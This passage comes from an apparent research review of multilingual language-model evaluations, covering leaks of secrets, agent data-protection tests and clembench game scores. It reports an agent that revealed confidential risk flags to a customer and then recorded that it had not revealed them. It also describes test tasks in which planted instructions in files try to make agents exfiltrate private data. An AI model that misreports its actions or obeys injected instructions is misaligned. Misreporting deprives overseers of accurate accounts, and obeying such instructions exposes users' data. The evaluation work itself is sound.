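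Holtzman and West conclude that all seven models leak, but the evidence for Gemini 2.5 Pro under the ordinary instruction is weak. The roughly 400 comparisons for each model apparently reuse the same 15 stories, so Gemini's score of 44.6% is not clearly different from chance. The evidence for GPT-5.4 is also doubtful, because two other models that read its stories chose correctly 43% and 50% of the time.

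Llama 3.1 8B, which named the secret most often in Spyfall, showed no detectable hints in its stories. Stories by the much larger Llama 3.3 70B gave the secret away in 84% of comparisons. A small model may therefore name the secret more often than a large one but hint at it less. Comparing languages requires both measures, because a model might name the secret more often in one language and hint at it more strongly in another.

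The form of the text also affects how much a model reveals. Short jokes revealed nothing about the secret, partly because models told the same stock joke whatever the secret was. Claude Opus 4.6 used one about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. Spyfall answers are also short, but they have to be about the secret, so these results do not apply directly to them.

Holtzman and West used only English words, so their results don't show whether hints are stronger in other languages. In a comparison across languages, a translated secrecy rule that sounds sterner or milder than the English original might change the result by itself. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that most of the recent models that leaked indirectly did so more when the instruction protected the secret more forcefully.

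### Confidential information in everyday tasks

The best multilingual evidence from outside games comes from government AI safety institutes. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested two anonymous agents (models that can use tools such as email and files) in English and eight other languages. Model A is a larger closed model, and Model B is a smaller open-weight one. The exercise is older than the 2026 paper, as *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), by the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, first appeared in July 2025.

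In each language, 79 tasks involved sensitive information. In 29 of them, the user asked for something harmful, such as another person's chat history. In another 25, the user made an ordinary request, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction to send private data elsewhere. The remaining 25 were ordinary requests that a careless agent could handle unsafely, such as posting the tweets in a file when one of them contains a password.

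These last tasks are the closest to keeping a secret, but the agent has to notice the danger itself, while a Spyfall player is told to be discreet. The figures below show the percentage of these tasks that human annotators marked as passed. The institutes of Japan and Australia published different figures for English, so both appear.

| Language | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 68 and 72 | 28 and 12 |
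| Japanese | 72 | 35 |
| Swahili | 72 | 28 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 68 | 48 |

These results show no sign of an English advantage. But each task counts for four percentage points, and each agent attempted it only once per language. The annotators also differed by 16 points on Model B's English results, so only that model's gap between English and Chinese is larger than their disagreement. Over all 156 tasks, which included fraud, English was slightly ahead, but Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across models and types of task.

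An agent could also fail these 25 tasks without leaking anything, either by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to use the tools. The Australian team attributed most of Model B's poor English result to tool failures.

Tool failures can also make an agent look safe. Across all the sensitive-information tasks, Model B did eight points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that checked the Farsi results found many more failed tool calls than in English, and the agents often only half-finished harmful tasks in Farsi that they completed in English. The team concluded that the agents were less capable in Farsi, not safer, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. Llama's forfeits in Spyfall raise the same problem, since a model that forfeits early has fewer chances to reveal anything.

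In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) separated such cases. Korean and Singaporean institutes tested three agents on 12 workplace tasks but did not compare languages. For each task, they wrote separate yes/no questions about whether the agent did the work correctly and whether it protected the data. If the agent never sent an email, a question about what the email revealed counted as "not applicable" and did not improve its safety score. In the Korean institute's runs, up to 19% of the safety questions were not applicable, depending on the agent and the set of tasks. A Spyfall study could similarly report how many games ended before the players had made a given number of statements.

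Some of the tasks had explicit secrecy rules. In one, a pushy customer asked about a delayed laptop and demanded the supplier's name and prices, which the agent was not allowed to reveal. In the Singaporean institute's runs, two of the three agents handled the order correctly every time but also broke at least one safety requirement each time. The third agent met every safety requirement in every run.

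Another agent showed in its reasoning that it understood it must not tell a customer about internal risk flags on the account. It then listed the flags in its message to the customer and afterwards recorded that it had not revealed them.

### Detecting leaks

All these results depend on detecting leaks. Wibowo and colleagues define a leak but do not state how they found leaks in the 9,000 games. The games contain well over 100,000 questions and answers, so the researchers probably did not read them all. The usual methods are searching for the secret word, using a second model as a judge, and having people read the games, and each produces different errors.

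**Word matching.** An exact search misses inflected forms of the secret, just as it missed the Hindi *kamre*. Finnish *kirjoissa*, "in the books", does not contain *kirja*, "book". Searching for the shorter *kirj* would find it, but would also find *kirje*, "letter". In Arabic, the vowels inside a word can change, as when *madrasa*, "school", becomes *madaris* in the plural. Software that reduces each word to its dictionary form can help if it works well in that language.

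In Egyptian Arabic, the Spyfall list spells "aeroplane" the Egyptian way, *tayyara*, but most of the models wrote mainly in Modern Standard Arabic, where the word is *ta'ira*. A search for the Egyptian spelling would miss the standard one. If Wibowo and colleagues used such a search, the low leak rates in Egyptian Arabic may be partly due to missed leaks.

Word matching can also raise false alarms. The generic places in the Indonesian list include "Spa", which a simple search would find inside *transparan*, "transparent". The Spyfall prompts also tell players to think before replying in JSON. A program that searches the whole output could find the secret in the reasoning, where naming it does no harm unless the engine passes that text on, so the search should cover only what the other players see.

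A search for leaks can produce hundreds of false alarms. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can build AI agents, used a deliberately oversensitive search to check whether the answers had leaked to the agents. The search produced 348 hits in seven tasks, and human readers found no real leaks among them. One phrase that triggered it was "ground truth", which the agents were using for their own test cases.

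A judge model can recognise a paraphrase or an inflected form, but its reliability may vary with the language. In tests by Seah and colleagues, the better of two judges disagreed with human annotators on 15 to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The judges were usually more lenient than people but stricter in Chinese, so comparing languages by their verdicts could show differences that come only from the judging.

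An average may also hide errors in opposite directions. On the 25 careless-handling tasks in English, one judge passed 72% of Model B's attempts, while the Japanese annotators passed 28%. On the tasks with planted instructions, the same judge passed 28% of Model A's English attempts, while the annotators passed 84%.

Judges seem to agree with human annotators more often when the questions are narrower. Baek and colleagues asked their judge about specific facts, such as whether an email contained an API key (a password for software), instead of whether the agent had behaved safely. The judge agreed with the annotators on 95.6% of the questions in the Korean runs and 99.3% in the Singaporean ones. The models and tasks also differed from those in the earlier exercise, so the narrower questions may not be the only reason for the improvement.

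*Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of 15 agents, combined word matching with a judge model to decide whether an agent had leaked something. The two methods agreed on 97.7% of decisions. On a 10% sample of the benchmark, two human annotators agreed with the combined result at a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Kappa is useful here because leaks are often rare, and a detector can then score high on simple agreement without finding any. Gemma leaked in 1.6% of its Indonesian Spyfall games, so a detector that never reported a leak would agree with a perfect human reader in 98.4% of those games.

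Human readers who know the language can judge context, but they also disagree with each other, as the two sets of English figures for Model B show. They need a rule for borderline cases, such as when a player names the secret's category or includes the secret in a list of possibilities. At least two people should read some of the same games in each language to measure how much they disagree.

The effect of detection errors on a leak rate is easy to calculate. If p is the true share of games with a leak, s the share of those games that the detector finds, and f the share of clean games that it wrongly flags, then:

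measured leak rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose a model leaks the secret in 20% of its games in both English and Finnish, and the detector raises no false alarms. If the detector finds 95% of the leaks in English but only 60% in Finnish, the measured rates will be 19% and 12%, and the model will appear to keep secrets better in Finnish. False alarms matter most when leaks are rare. If the true leak rate is 2%, a detector that finds 90% of leaks and wrongly flags 2% of clean games will report a rate of 3.8%, and more than half of the games it flags will be clean.

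A practical procedure is to search for all known forms and translations of the secret, use a judge model to look for paraphrases, and have people read every game that either method flags. They should also read a random sample of the unflagged games in each language, since this is the only way to find out how many leaks both methods missed. The sample needs to be fairly large. If a sample of 100 contains no leaks, the true share of unflagged games with a leak could still be as high as 3.7%, which is more than Gemma's measured leak rate in Indonesian.

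## Measuring broken formats and unfinished games

A forfeit in Spyfall makes leaks harder to count, but it is also a failure to follow the rules. The fullest results on such failures across languages come from Hakimov and colleagues, who had nine models play 14 games in the 24 official EU languages and in Arabic, Chinese, Russian, Serbian, Turkish and Ukrainian. Each model played 400 episodes per language, except in Chinese, where it played 380 because Wordle was not included. Copies of the same model filled any other roles. The study covers about 108,000 episodes in total.

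| Game | Task | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Describe a word without using forbidden words | 20 |
| Codenames | Link several words on a board with a single clue word | 35 |
| Wordle | Work out a five-letter word from feedback on each guess | 20 |
| Reference Game | Describe one of three small pictures so that a partner can pick it out | 30 |
| Image Game | Dictate a grid picture to a partner who redraws it | 40 |
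| GuessWhat | Find an object by asking yes/no questions | 30 |
| Match-It | Find out by talking whether two pictures are the same | 20 |
| Private & Shared | Keep track of what a partner already knows | 25 |
| Deal or No Deal | Divide items that each player values differently | 10 |
| Hot Air Balloon | Agree on which items to throw overboard | 15 |
| Clean Up | Sort objects into the right places together | 45 |
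| TextMapWorld (three versions) | Find a way through rooms described in text | 50, 30 and 30 |

Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, are commercial, and both now have successors. The other seven are open-weight and range in size from the Swiss Apertus-1.5-8B, with 8 billion parameters, to Mistral-Large-3, with 675 billion.

### From a reply to a result

Chalamalasetti and colleagues print an English Taboo episode from 2023 in which the target word is "street" and the forbidden words are "road", "asphalt" and "drive". The describer replies, "CLUE: A place where cars and people share the same space." The parser, the part of the engine that extracts the move from a reply, finds the "CLUE:" tag and removes it. The engine then checks the clue for the target word and the forbidden words. The clue contains none of them, so the engine passes it to the guesser. The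 guesser replies, "GUESS: Street", and the episode ends in success.

The quality score for Taboo is 100 divided by the number of rounds needed, so this episode scores 100. A correct guess in the second round would score 50 and one in the third 33. If the third guess is also wrong, the players lose and score 0. In another episode, the describer had to explain "Israel" but left out "CLUE:". The engine aborted that episode, so it has no quality score.

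Some games let a player try again after an invalid reply instead of aborting immediately. In a version of Wordle, GPT-4 guessed "screen", received a message from the engine that the word should have five letters, and tried "panel" instead, so the episode continued. A model can therefore complete 100% of its games despite giving many invalid replies. The 2023 version of clembench also counts invalid replies separately, and it would help if researchers comparing rule-following between languages published that count too.

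In principle, an aborted episode differs from a lost one. In *Playpen* (Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2025), a system for training models on these games, an episode ends either in a final state, which completes the game, or in an abort state. A describer whose partner never guesses the word has completed the game and lost, whereas leaving out the tag aborts it.

Whether a describer's use of a forbidden word counts as a loss or an abort is less clear. The 2023 prompt tells the describer "then you lose", but the scoring rules for the same game record an abort if any player fails to follow the rules. Chalamalasetti and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4 left some Taboo episodes unfinished because models have trouble obeying a rule of the form "don't say X". That explanation makes sense only if a forbidden word aborted the episode. Beyer, Chalamalasetti and colleagues corrected some of the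 parsing and scoring rules in *clembench-2024* (2024). Hakimov and colleagues do not specify how they treated forbidden words in 2026.

The choice affects the completion rate but not the combined score for Taboo. Suppose that in 20 episodes the guesser succeeds at once in 12 and never succeeds in 4, and the describer uses a forbidden word in the remaining 4:

| Forbidden word counts as | Completion rate | Quality of completed episodes | Product |
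|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | 80% | 75 | 60 |
| Loss | 100% | 60 | 60 |

The product is the same because, within one game, the number of completed episodes cancels out. If a model completes *a* of *n* episodes and scores *S* points in all, then:

completion × quality = (a / n) × (S / a) = S / n

This is the average score with every aborted episode counted as zero. Published Taboo scores are therefore comparable whichever rule applied, but completion rates are not.

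### Completion, quality and the clemscore

To summarise all the games in one number, clembench averages the completion rates of the games, averages their quality scores, and multiplies the two averages. The result is the clemscore:

clemscore = mean completion rate × mean quality score / 100

Each game has the same weight in these averages, however many episodes it has. One aborted episode of Deal or No Deal therefore lowers a model's overall completion rate by 0.7 points, while one aborted episode of the longest TextMapWorld version lowers it by 0.14. A game that fails entirely in one language lowers the average for that language by about seven points. One game, Clean Up, also accounts for most of GPT-5.4's lower quality score in Spanish. GPT-5.4 scored 100 on it in English, but no model scored above 5 on it in Spanish.

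Google's Gemma-4-26B had a clemscore of 50.6 in English and 16.9 in Irish, about a third of the English score. Both parts of the score were lower in Irish. The model completed 75.1% of its episodes in English and 52.5% in Irish, and the quality of the completed episodes fell from 67.5 to 32.1. Completion in Irish was 70% of its English level and quality was 48%, and multiplying the two gives about a third.

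Logarithms can divide this fall between the two causes, because they turn multiplication into addition:

- completion: ln(75.1 / 52.5) = 0.36
- quality: ln(67.5 / 32.1) = 0.74
- total: 0.36 + 0.74 = 1.10

Unfinished episodes account for 0.36 of the 1.10 fall, or about a third, and poorer play accounts for the rest. The next table shows the same calculation for all nine models.

| Model | Completion, English | Completion, Irish | Quality, English | Quality, Irish | Share of the fall due to completion |
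|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 93.6 | 91.3 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.1 | 85.9 | 89.6 | 88.9 | 92% |
| GLM-5.2 | 88.4 | 76.4 | 74.3 | 53.0 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87.1 | 70.7 | 74.3 | 53.4 | 39% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 91.9 | 65.9 | 74.2 | 46.2 | 41% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 75.1 | 52.5 | 67.5 | 32.1 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 83.9 | 77.2 | 66.3 | 41.9 | 15% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 79.5 | 47.6 | 68.7 | 40.5 | 49% |
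| Apertus-1.5-8B | 53.4 | 40.1 | 40.1 | 17.2 | 25% |

For all seven open-weight models, poorer play explains at least half of the drop. The commercial models' drop was much smaller and came mostly from episodes they did not complete. When they completed a game, they played almost as well in Irish as in English. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's drop came from the Reference Game, where it scored 3 in Irish and 100 in English. Claude scored 97 in Irish on the same game, so the pictures and rules were evidently usable, but the parser may have rejected GPT-5.4's way of answering.

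Gemma's English result may also be misleading. In the Reference Game, it scored 17 in English and 97 in German. In the Image Game, it scored 7 in English and 84 in German. If a problem with the format caused the low English scores, the clemscores understate how much Gemma's performance drops from English to Irish.

Completion and quality are also less independent than the calculation implies, because a model that plays badly often needs more turns, and each extra turn is another chance to break a rule. Suppose 95% of a model's replies in Taboo are valid. If the guesser succeeds in the first round, the episode needs two valid replies, and 90% of such episodes will be completed. An episode that goes to three rounds needs six valid replies, and only 74% of those episodes will be completed. Poor play may therefore have indirectly caused some of Gemma's unfinished games in Irish.

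Aborted episodes can also inflate the quality score of the remaining ones. In 2023, when GPT-4 played both roles in Taboo, it completed 94.9% of episodes with a quality score of 76.2. With the weaker GPT-3.5 as the guesser, the completion rate fell to 66.1% but quality rose to 93.6, probably because difficult episodes went on longer and GPT-3.5 broke the format before they ended, leaving mostly easy ones. GPT-4 with itself still did better overall, getting the word in 48 of 59 episodes, compared with 37 for the mixed pair.

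The clemscore averages each of its two parts across games before multiplying them, and this order also affects the result. Multiplying the parts for each game first, then averaging the 14 products, would give Gemma 22.4 in Irish instead of 16.9, because the games it completes most often tend to be those it plays best. Either method is defensible, but a comparison between languages should use the same one.

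### Completion across languages

The figures below are averages over the nine models.

| Language | Completion rate | Quality | Clemscore |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 84.7 | 68.6 | 60.3 |
| Russian | 84.6 | 68.6 | 59.4 |
| French | 84.5 | 67.3 | 58.5 |
| English | 83.5 | 72.1 | 61.9 |
| Finnish | 82.1 | 66.4 | 56.2 |
| Chinese | 80.5 | 73.1 | 60.8 |
| Lithuanian | 74.3 | 60.4 | 46.6 |
| Arabic | 73.8 | 63.9 | 49.3 |
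| Maltese | 72.1 | 54.5 | 44.3 |
| Irish | 67.7 | 51.6 | 38.4 |

English has the highest clemscore of the 30 languages but only the seventh-highest completion rate, behind German, Russian, French, Polish, Dutch and Swedish. The differences in completion rate among these seven are too small to matter, because each model played each language only once. For a model that completes three quarters of its episodes, chance can move the rate by four or five points in either direction, and even the average over nine models can easily vary by a point or more. The results give no sign that models follow the rules of these games better in English than in other large European languages. English has a higher clemscore than these languages because of its quality of play, where it is 3.5 points ahead of German.

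Chinese has a slightly higher quality score than English, but the score would probably be lower if the Chinese games included Wordle, in which every model did poorly. Hakimov and colleagues estimate that leaving Wordle out raised the Chinese clemscores by two to six points.

The drop in Irish and Maltese is far too large to be due to chance. Both languages have few speakers, but that doesn't fully explain the differences between languages. Arabic has over 300 million speakers in the countries counted by Hakimov and colleagues, yet its completion rate was the third-lowest, below those of Estonian and Latvian. The games were playable in every language, since at least one model completed 86% or more of its episodes in each.

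Differences between models are larger than differences between languages. Across all 30 languages, GPT-5.4 completed 96.7% of its episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 90.2%, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, 88.0%. Mistral-Large-3 completed 67.1% and Apertus-1.5-8B 47.7%. The range was wider in Maltese, where GPT-5.4 completed 99.8%, Mistral 36.6%, and Apertus 28.9%. Mistral's result is surprising because Gemma and Qwen3.6, which are a small fraction of its size, completed 71.0% and 83.3% of their Maltese games.

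Hakimov and colleagues emphasise the gap between commercial and open-weight models. In all 24 official EU languages, both commercial models had higher clemscores than every open-weight model. The margin between the weaker commercial model and the best open-weight model ranged from 5.6 points in Greek to 35.8 in Irish. All seven open-weight models scored lowest in either Irish or Maltese. GPT-5.4, by contrast, scored 92.0 in Maltese and 91.8 in English.

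However, this gap comes mainly from differences in how well the models play. GLM-5.2 completed nearly as many episodes as Claude, but its average quality was 71.0, against Claude's 87.5. By the logarithmic method, quality accounts for almost nine tenths of the difference. In Romanian, GLM completed 86.9% of its episodes, more than either commercial model, but still had a much lower clemscore. An organisation that needs only replies in a fixed format might therefore find the best open-weight model adequate in many languages where its clemscore looks poor. In Irish, it could still expect nearly a quarter of the games to break down.

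In an earlier and much smaller experiment, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested six models on the Reference Game in nine languages, using prompts translated by native speakers. GPT-4 Turbo completed 99.4% of its Telugu episodes, but the guesser chose the right picture in only 35% of them, when picking at random would give 33%. The model could produce replies in the required format without conveying anything useful about the pictures. In Chinese it had the opposite problem, completing only 72.8% of episodes but choosing correctly in 89% of those, slightly more than in English. The small Llama 3 8B completed every English and Chinese episode and none in Turkish. These models are long out of date, and GPT-5.4 scored 100 on the Turkish and Chinese versions in 2026, but the Telugu result still shows why a high completion rate shouldn't be taken as evidence that a model understands the language.

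### Taboo scores and forbidden words

Taboo is the only one of the 14 games built around words the player must not say, so it is the closest to a secret-keeping task. The scores below combine completion and quality.

| Model | English | German | Finnish | Chinese | Maltese | Irish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95 | 79 | 98 | 93 | 82 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98 | 88 | 95 | 93 | 81 | 85 |
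| GLM-5.2 | 92 | 77 | 78 | 100 | 58 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72 | 77 | 85 | 95 | 65 | 40 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 98 | 74 | 67 | 98 | 15 | 7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 72 | 60 | 45 | 88 | 28 | 25 |
| Apertus-1.5-8B | 42 | 30 | 20 | 65 | 15 | 5 |

For comparison, Beyer and her co-authors scored 80.5 when they played the English game themselves in 2024, with different words. The best models now score higher in most of these languages.

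Each score comes from only 20 episodes, so a single episode can change it by five points. GPT-5.4's 16-point difference between English and German could be chance, but Nemotron's fall from 98 in English to 7 in Irish is too large to be chance. The words also differ between languages, because Hakimov and colleagues drew them from each language's part of ConceptNet, a public database of related words. The Chinese words may be easier, which could explain why four of the seven models, including the Swiss model Apertus, scored higher in Chinese than in English.

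These scores do not show how often the describer used a forbidden word. Nemotron's score of 7 in Irish might come from missing tags, forbidden words, clues that nobody could understand, or a mixture of all three. To find out, someone would have to count each kind of failure in the transcripts.

Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) made such a count for forbidden words in Italian in *Don't Say It!*. They took 194 cards from a printed edition of the game, each with five forbidden words, and asked two small open-weight models for descriptions of at most 30 words. The prompt also banned any word with the same root as a forbidden one. Software reduced the words in each description to their stems and dictionary forms to detect related forms as well as exact matches.

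| Model | Valid descriptions when the prompt did not mention the forbidden words | Valid descriptions when it banned them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 91.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning | | 97.4% |

The first column shows that without the ban, the models used a forbidden word or a related form in at least two thirds of their descriptions, which makes this test harder than avoiding an arbitrary keyword. The ban removed most of these uses, and gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, followed it much better when it could reason before answering.

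With reasoning, all of gpt-oss-20b's remaining breaches were related forms of the words on the card, so a search for the exact words would have missed them all.

Descriptions could follow the ban and still be poor. Candussio and colleagues gave each description to a model and checked whether the first token of the target word was among the model's ten most likely tokens. For Gemma's descriptions under the ban, it was in 11.3% of cases when another copy of Gemma guessed and 3.6% when gpt-oss-20b did. The test is harsh, partly because both guessers are small models, but its results are consistent with those of the Telugu games.

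## Translating a test and checking that it still works

GPT-5.4's score of 3 in the Irish Reference Game could mean that the model can't describe pictures in Irish, or that the translation damaged the game. Anyone who translates a game therefore has to test it like any other software. The natural order is to translate the files, build the word lists, have native speakers check both, run a small pilot, and then search the scores for results that make no sense.

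### Prompts, parser rules and feedback

The Taboo prompt requires the describer to begin with "CLUE:", and the parser looks for the same tag. If a translator writes *HINWEIS:* in the German prompt but *TIPP:* in the parser, every response that follows the prompt will break the format the parser expects, even though both words are good German for "clue". The messages that the engine sends during play must also use the same words.

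Hakimov and colleagues had GPT-5.2 translate all the files of a game in one pass. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compared the translation with the original, checked that the prompt and the parser still agreed, and corrected errors. Using models from two companies makes it more likely that one catches the other's habitual mistakes. Neither model played the games, but newer models from the same companies did, and they took the top two places. Part of their lead could come from the translation if models follow instructions more easily when a related model wrote them, but nobody seems to have tested this.

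Cheng and colleagues avoided most of the matching problem by leaving the action words in English. Their German poker rules explain in German what a bet is, but the player must still write "[bet]", so the same parser works in every language and always matches the prompt. However, this means the game is never entirely in German, and a model that writes *setzen* breaks a rule that is almost impossible to break in English. Full translation, as in clembench, is a purer test of a language, but it makes mismatches between the prompt and the parser more likely.

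In their full collection of 65 games, a program protects the text that must not change by replacing each action word, and each slot that the engine fills in later, with a special marker before translation. Afterwards it checks that all the markers are still there and puts the originals back. Only three of the twelve marker designs they tried came through machine translation intact in every script. A second program reads each game's code to find which keywords the parser accepts, then checks that the translated rules still contain them.

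After these checks, none of the 390 translated games in a six-language audit had missing keywords. But a language model that checked the meaning of the same translations flagged 2.9% of them, and a stronger model confirmed ten errors, including a reversed objective and a wrong quantity. All ten were in games that no person had inspected. Such errors are hard to notice during play because a player given a reversed objective, for example, still makes legal moves and finishes the game, but loses.

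### Word lists

Some games also need words, which Hakimov and colleagues took both from local sources and from a translation of the English list. For Taboo, they searched ConceptNet for nouns with at least three closely related words and used the three most strongly related as the forbidden words. They merged inflected forms so that a plural would not count as a separate word. For Wordle, they took five-letter nouns from collections of grammatically annotated text, and accepted any five-letter word found in the Wikipedia for the language being tested as a guess.

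The word lists for Codenames and GuessWhat were translated from English, because these games need common, unambiguous nouns and automatic extraction can't guarantee them. Translation also gives every language the same items, so results can be compared item by item. The drawback is that some words lose the associations that made them useful. For example, English "bank" can link to money or a river, while German *Bank* can link to money or a bench. Lists made separately for each language avoid this problem, but they may differ in difficulty.

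Some games don't work in certain languages, such as Wordle in Chinese. It is reasonable to leave such a game out of the test in that language, but comparisons with other languages should then leave it out too. On the 13 games that English and Chinese share, GPT-5.4 scores 94.1 in English and 91.7 in Chinese. When the averages include every game available in each language, the English score drops to 91.9 and the gap nearly disappears.

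Some mismatches between a game and a language are less obvious. Croatian treats *lj* as a single letter, so *ljeto* ("summer") has five characters but four letters, and a model that counts letters the Croatian way would reject it as a five-letter word. In Arabic, GPT-5.4 scored 2 in Wordle and the other eight models scored 0. One possible cause is that Arabic writing normally omits short vowels, but dictionary forms sometimes include them as extra marks. If the secret words have these marks and the permitted guesses from Wikipedia don't, nobody could ever win. This is only a guess, but checking the word list would confirm it or rule it out in a few minutes.

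### Native speakers and machine checks

The two projects differ most in who checked the translations.

| | Languages | Translator | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| clembench | 30 (including English) | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 for all, native speakers for six |
| TextArena, tier A | 8 (including English) | GPT-5.2 | Native speakers |
| TextArena, tier B | 42 | Llama 3.1 405B or Qwen2.5 72B | Claude Opus 4.8 |
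| TextArena, tiers C and E | About 140 | NLLB-200, a translation model | Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 72B |

Native speakers checked clembench in six of its 30 languages: German, Russian, Chinese, Turkish, Greek and Hungarian. They read the translated files and compared the parser with the prompt. The files needed few changes, mostly to keywords and punctuation, but the parser depends on both, so small corrections can matter a lot. Hakimov and colleagues applied each round of corrections to all 30 languages, though a correction to German can't fix a mistake that exists only in Irish.

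For tier A, Cheng and colleagues translated the games back into English with Google Translate and had native speakers judge whether the result still described the intended game. The three native speakers they mention rarely found a serious problem. They don't specify whether there were three speakers per language or three in total.

Back-translation can miss errors. If "draw a card" is translated into German as *zeichne eine Karte*, it means "sketch a card". Translated back into English, it may well read "draw a card" again, so the check misses the error. Back-translation can also flag correct translations as errors when the return translation is poor. In Hausa, Yoruba and Twi, it produced 108, 162 and 317 apparent errors respectively, and essentially none were real.

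Cheng and colleagues describe the check for the smallest languages in two ways. In the main text, they have two models judge the back-translations, but in the appendix they reject that method and have the models compare the English directly with the translation, one sentence or phrase at a time. The direct comparison produced no mistakes on a control set with known answers. When a model judged many strings at once, it found only about a third of the deliberate errors. But the control doesn't show how well the models read Twi, and Cheng and colleagues concede in the appendix that only native speakers can help with the weakest languages.

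A language reaches tier C if at least 85% of a sample of its strings are faithful translations. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests samples of 40 strings. If so, a language that just passes, with 34 of 40, could have a true rate between 71% and 93%. Strings that fail the check revert to English, so the Irish version is 89% Irish and the Wolof version is 70% Wolof. This keeps known errors out of the game, but players then have to follow rules in two languages.

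### A pilot run

A pilot can begin without a language model. The clembench games run on software called clemcore, which includes a mock player, a small program that takes the place of a model. A game between two mock players shows whether the engine can load the files and reach the end. A native speaker can then write one perfect game and a few faulty ones in the target language. The engine should give the perfect game full marks and reject each faulty one for the right reason.

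The next step is a short run with the strongest model available. Five episodes of each of the 14 clembench games make 70 per language. GPT-5.4's 400 Spanish episodes cost about $33, so this pilot would cost about $6. It is too small to measure small differences, but it can reveal a game that no longer works after translation. If a model normally completes 90% of its episodes in a game, the chance of five aborts in a row is one in 100,000, so that result would suggest a problem with the translation.

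### Fault in the test or fault in the model?

The clearest fault in the clembench results is in Clean Up. In Spanish and Portuguese, all nine models scored 5 or less. In each of the other 28 languages, GPT-5.4 scored at least 99 and Claude Opus 4.8 at least 94. Both models did well in Maltese and Irish, so it is very hard to believe that they scored so low in Spanish because of poor Spanish.

The near-zero scores in Spanish Clean Up seem more likely to come from an error in the scoring, or in the translated statement of the goal, than from unreadable replies. GPT-5.4 completed 99.8% of its Spanish episodes on average over the 14 games. Even if every unfinished episode had been in Clean Up, it would still have completed about 97% of its episodes in that game. A parsing fault would not explain why models score close to zero in a game they complete.

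The Reference Game has a different problem. The table shows the five languages in which GPT-5.4 did badly, with German for comparison. GPT-5.4 scored 100 in every language not in the table.

| Language | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemma-4-26B | Apertus-1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish | 3 | 97 | 33 | 53 | 50 |
| Hungarian | 40 | 100 | 3 | 90 | 78 |
| Lithuanian | 10 | 97 | 20 | 73 | 86 |
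| Romanian | 13 | 97 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Slovenian | 30 | 93 | 3 | 0 | 86 |
| German | 100 | 97 | 93 | 97 | 90 |

Apertus, the weakest model in the study, beat GPT-5.4 in all five languages and got every Romanian episode right. Poor Romanian can't explain why Apertus ranked higher. GPT-5.4's Irish completion rate of 92.9% implies it finished only about one of its 30 Irish episodes in this game, and its score of 3 means it got that one right. The engine evidently rejected its replies before anyone could judge the descriptions.

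A translated test may reject a correct answer because of its wording. For example, a guesser may have to name a picture as "first", "second" or "third". The Irish for "first" is *céad*, but "the first one" is *an chéad cheann*. A parser that accepts only the dictionary form would reject this natural Irish answer but accept one from a model that copies *céad* from the prompt.

Such a rejection is sometimes correct. If the Irish prompt clearly requires *céad* alone, a strong model that writes a whole phrase has broken the rule. Someone has to read the rejected replies to find out. A fair method is to show a native speaker the prompt and the reply, without the model's name or the engine's verdict, and ask whether the reply does what the prompt requires. If it does, the parser is wrong. If two native speakers disagree, the prompt is probably unclear.

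When low scores come from real weakness in a language rather than a faulty translation of the test, stronger models usually still succeed, and the same weaker models fail in more than one game. In Irish Codenames, for example, GPT-5.4 scored 74 but no open-weight model scored above 11, and the Irish Taboo scores show a similar divide.

The scores still need this inspection after native speakers have checked the files. Hungarian was one of the six languages checked, but GPT-5.4, DeepSeek and Nemotron all did badly in the Hungarian Reference Game, and GPT-5.4 scored 3 in one Hungarian version of TextMapWorld.

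The original English version needs checking too. In the Image Game, Claude scored 45 in English and 95 in German, GLM-5.2 scored 38 and 96, and DeepSeek scored 38 and 92. Gemma's odd English result in this game fits this pattern. The English prompt may be less clear than its translation, or the English parser may be stricter. Either problem would make the gap between English and other languages look smaller than it is.

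It should be possible to find the cause of each fault. Hakimov and colleagues have published their code, and Chalamalasetti and colleagues maintain a public repository with the full outputs of clembench runs. For Clean Up, the first step is to compare the Spanish and Portuguese files with the Italian ones, since GPT-5.4 scored 100 in Italian.

### What a correction would change

Clean Up may explain why GPT-5.4 has a lower quality score in Spanish (85.4) than in English (93.6). If the model had scored 100 in this game instead of 5, its average Spanish quality over the 14 games would be:

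85.4 + (100 − 5) / 14 = 92.2

If GPT-5.4 played Clean Up as well in Spanish as in nearly every other language, its combined Spanish clemscore would rise from 85.2 to 92.0, slightly above its English score of 91.8. The whole Spanish deficit may therefore come from one faulty game, though this is an inference from the published scores.

In Irish, the correction raises the completion rate instead. If GPT-5.4 had finished all 30 episodes of the Reference Game, its Irish completion rate would rise from 92.9% to 99.8% and its clemscore from 84.9 to about 91. The assumption is less safe here because nobody has yet shown that the rejected replies were valid.

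### Chance

Even a sound test gives slightly different scores each time. Hakimov and colleagues ran each model once per language at temperature 1, where the model picks each token at random according to its calculated probabilities. They therefore did not measure how much scores vary between runs, and they warn against reading meaning into small differences.

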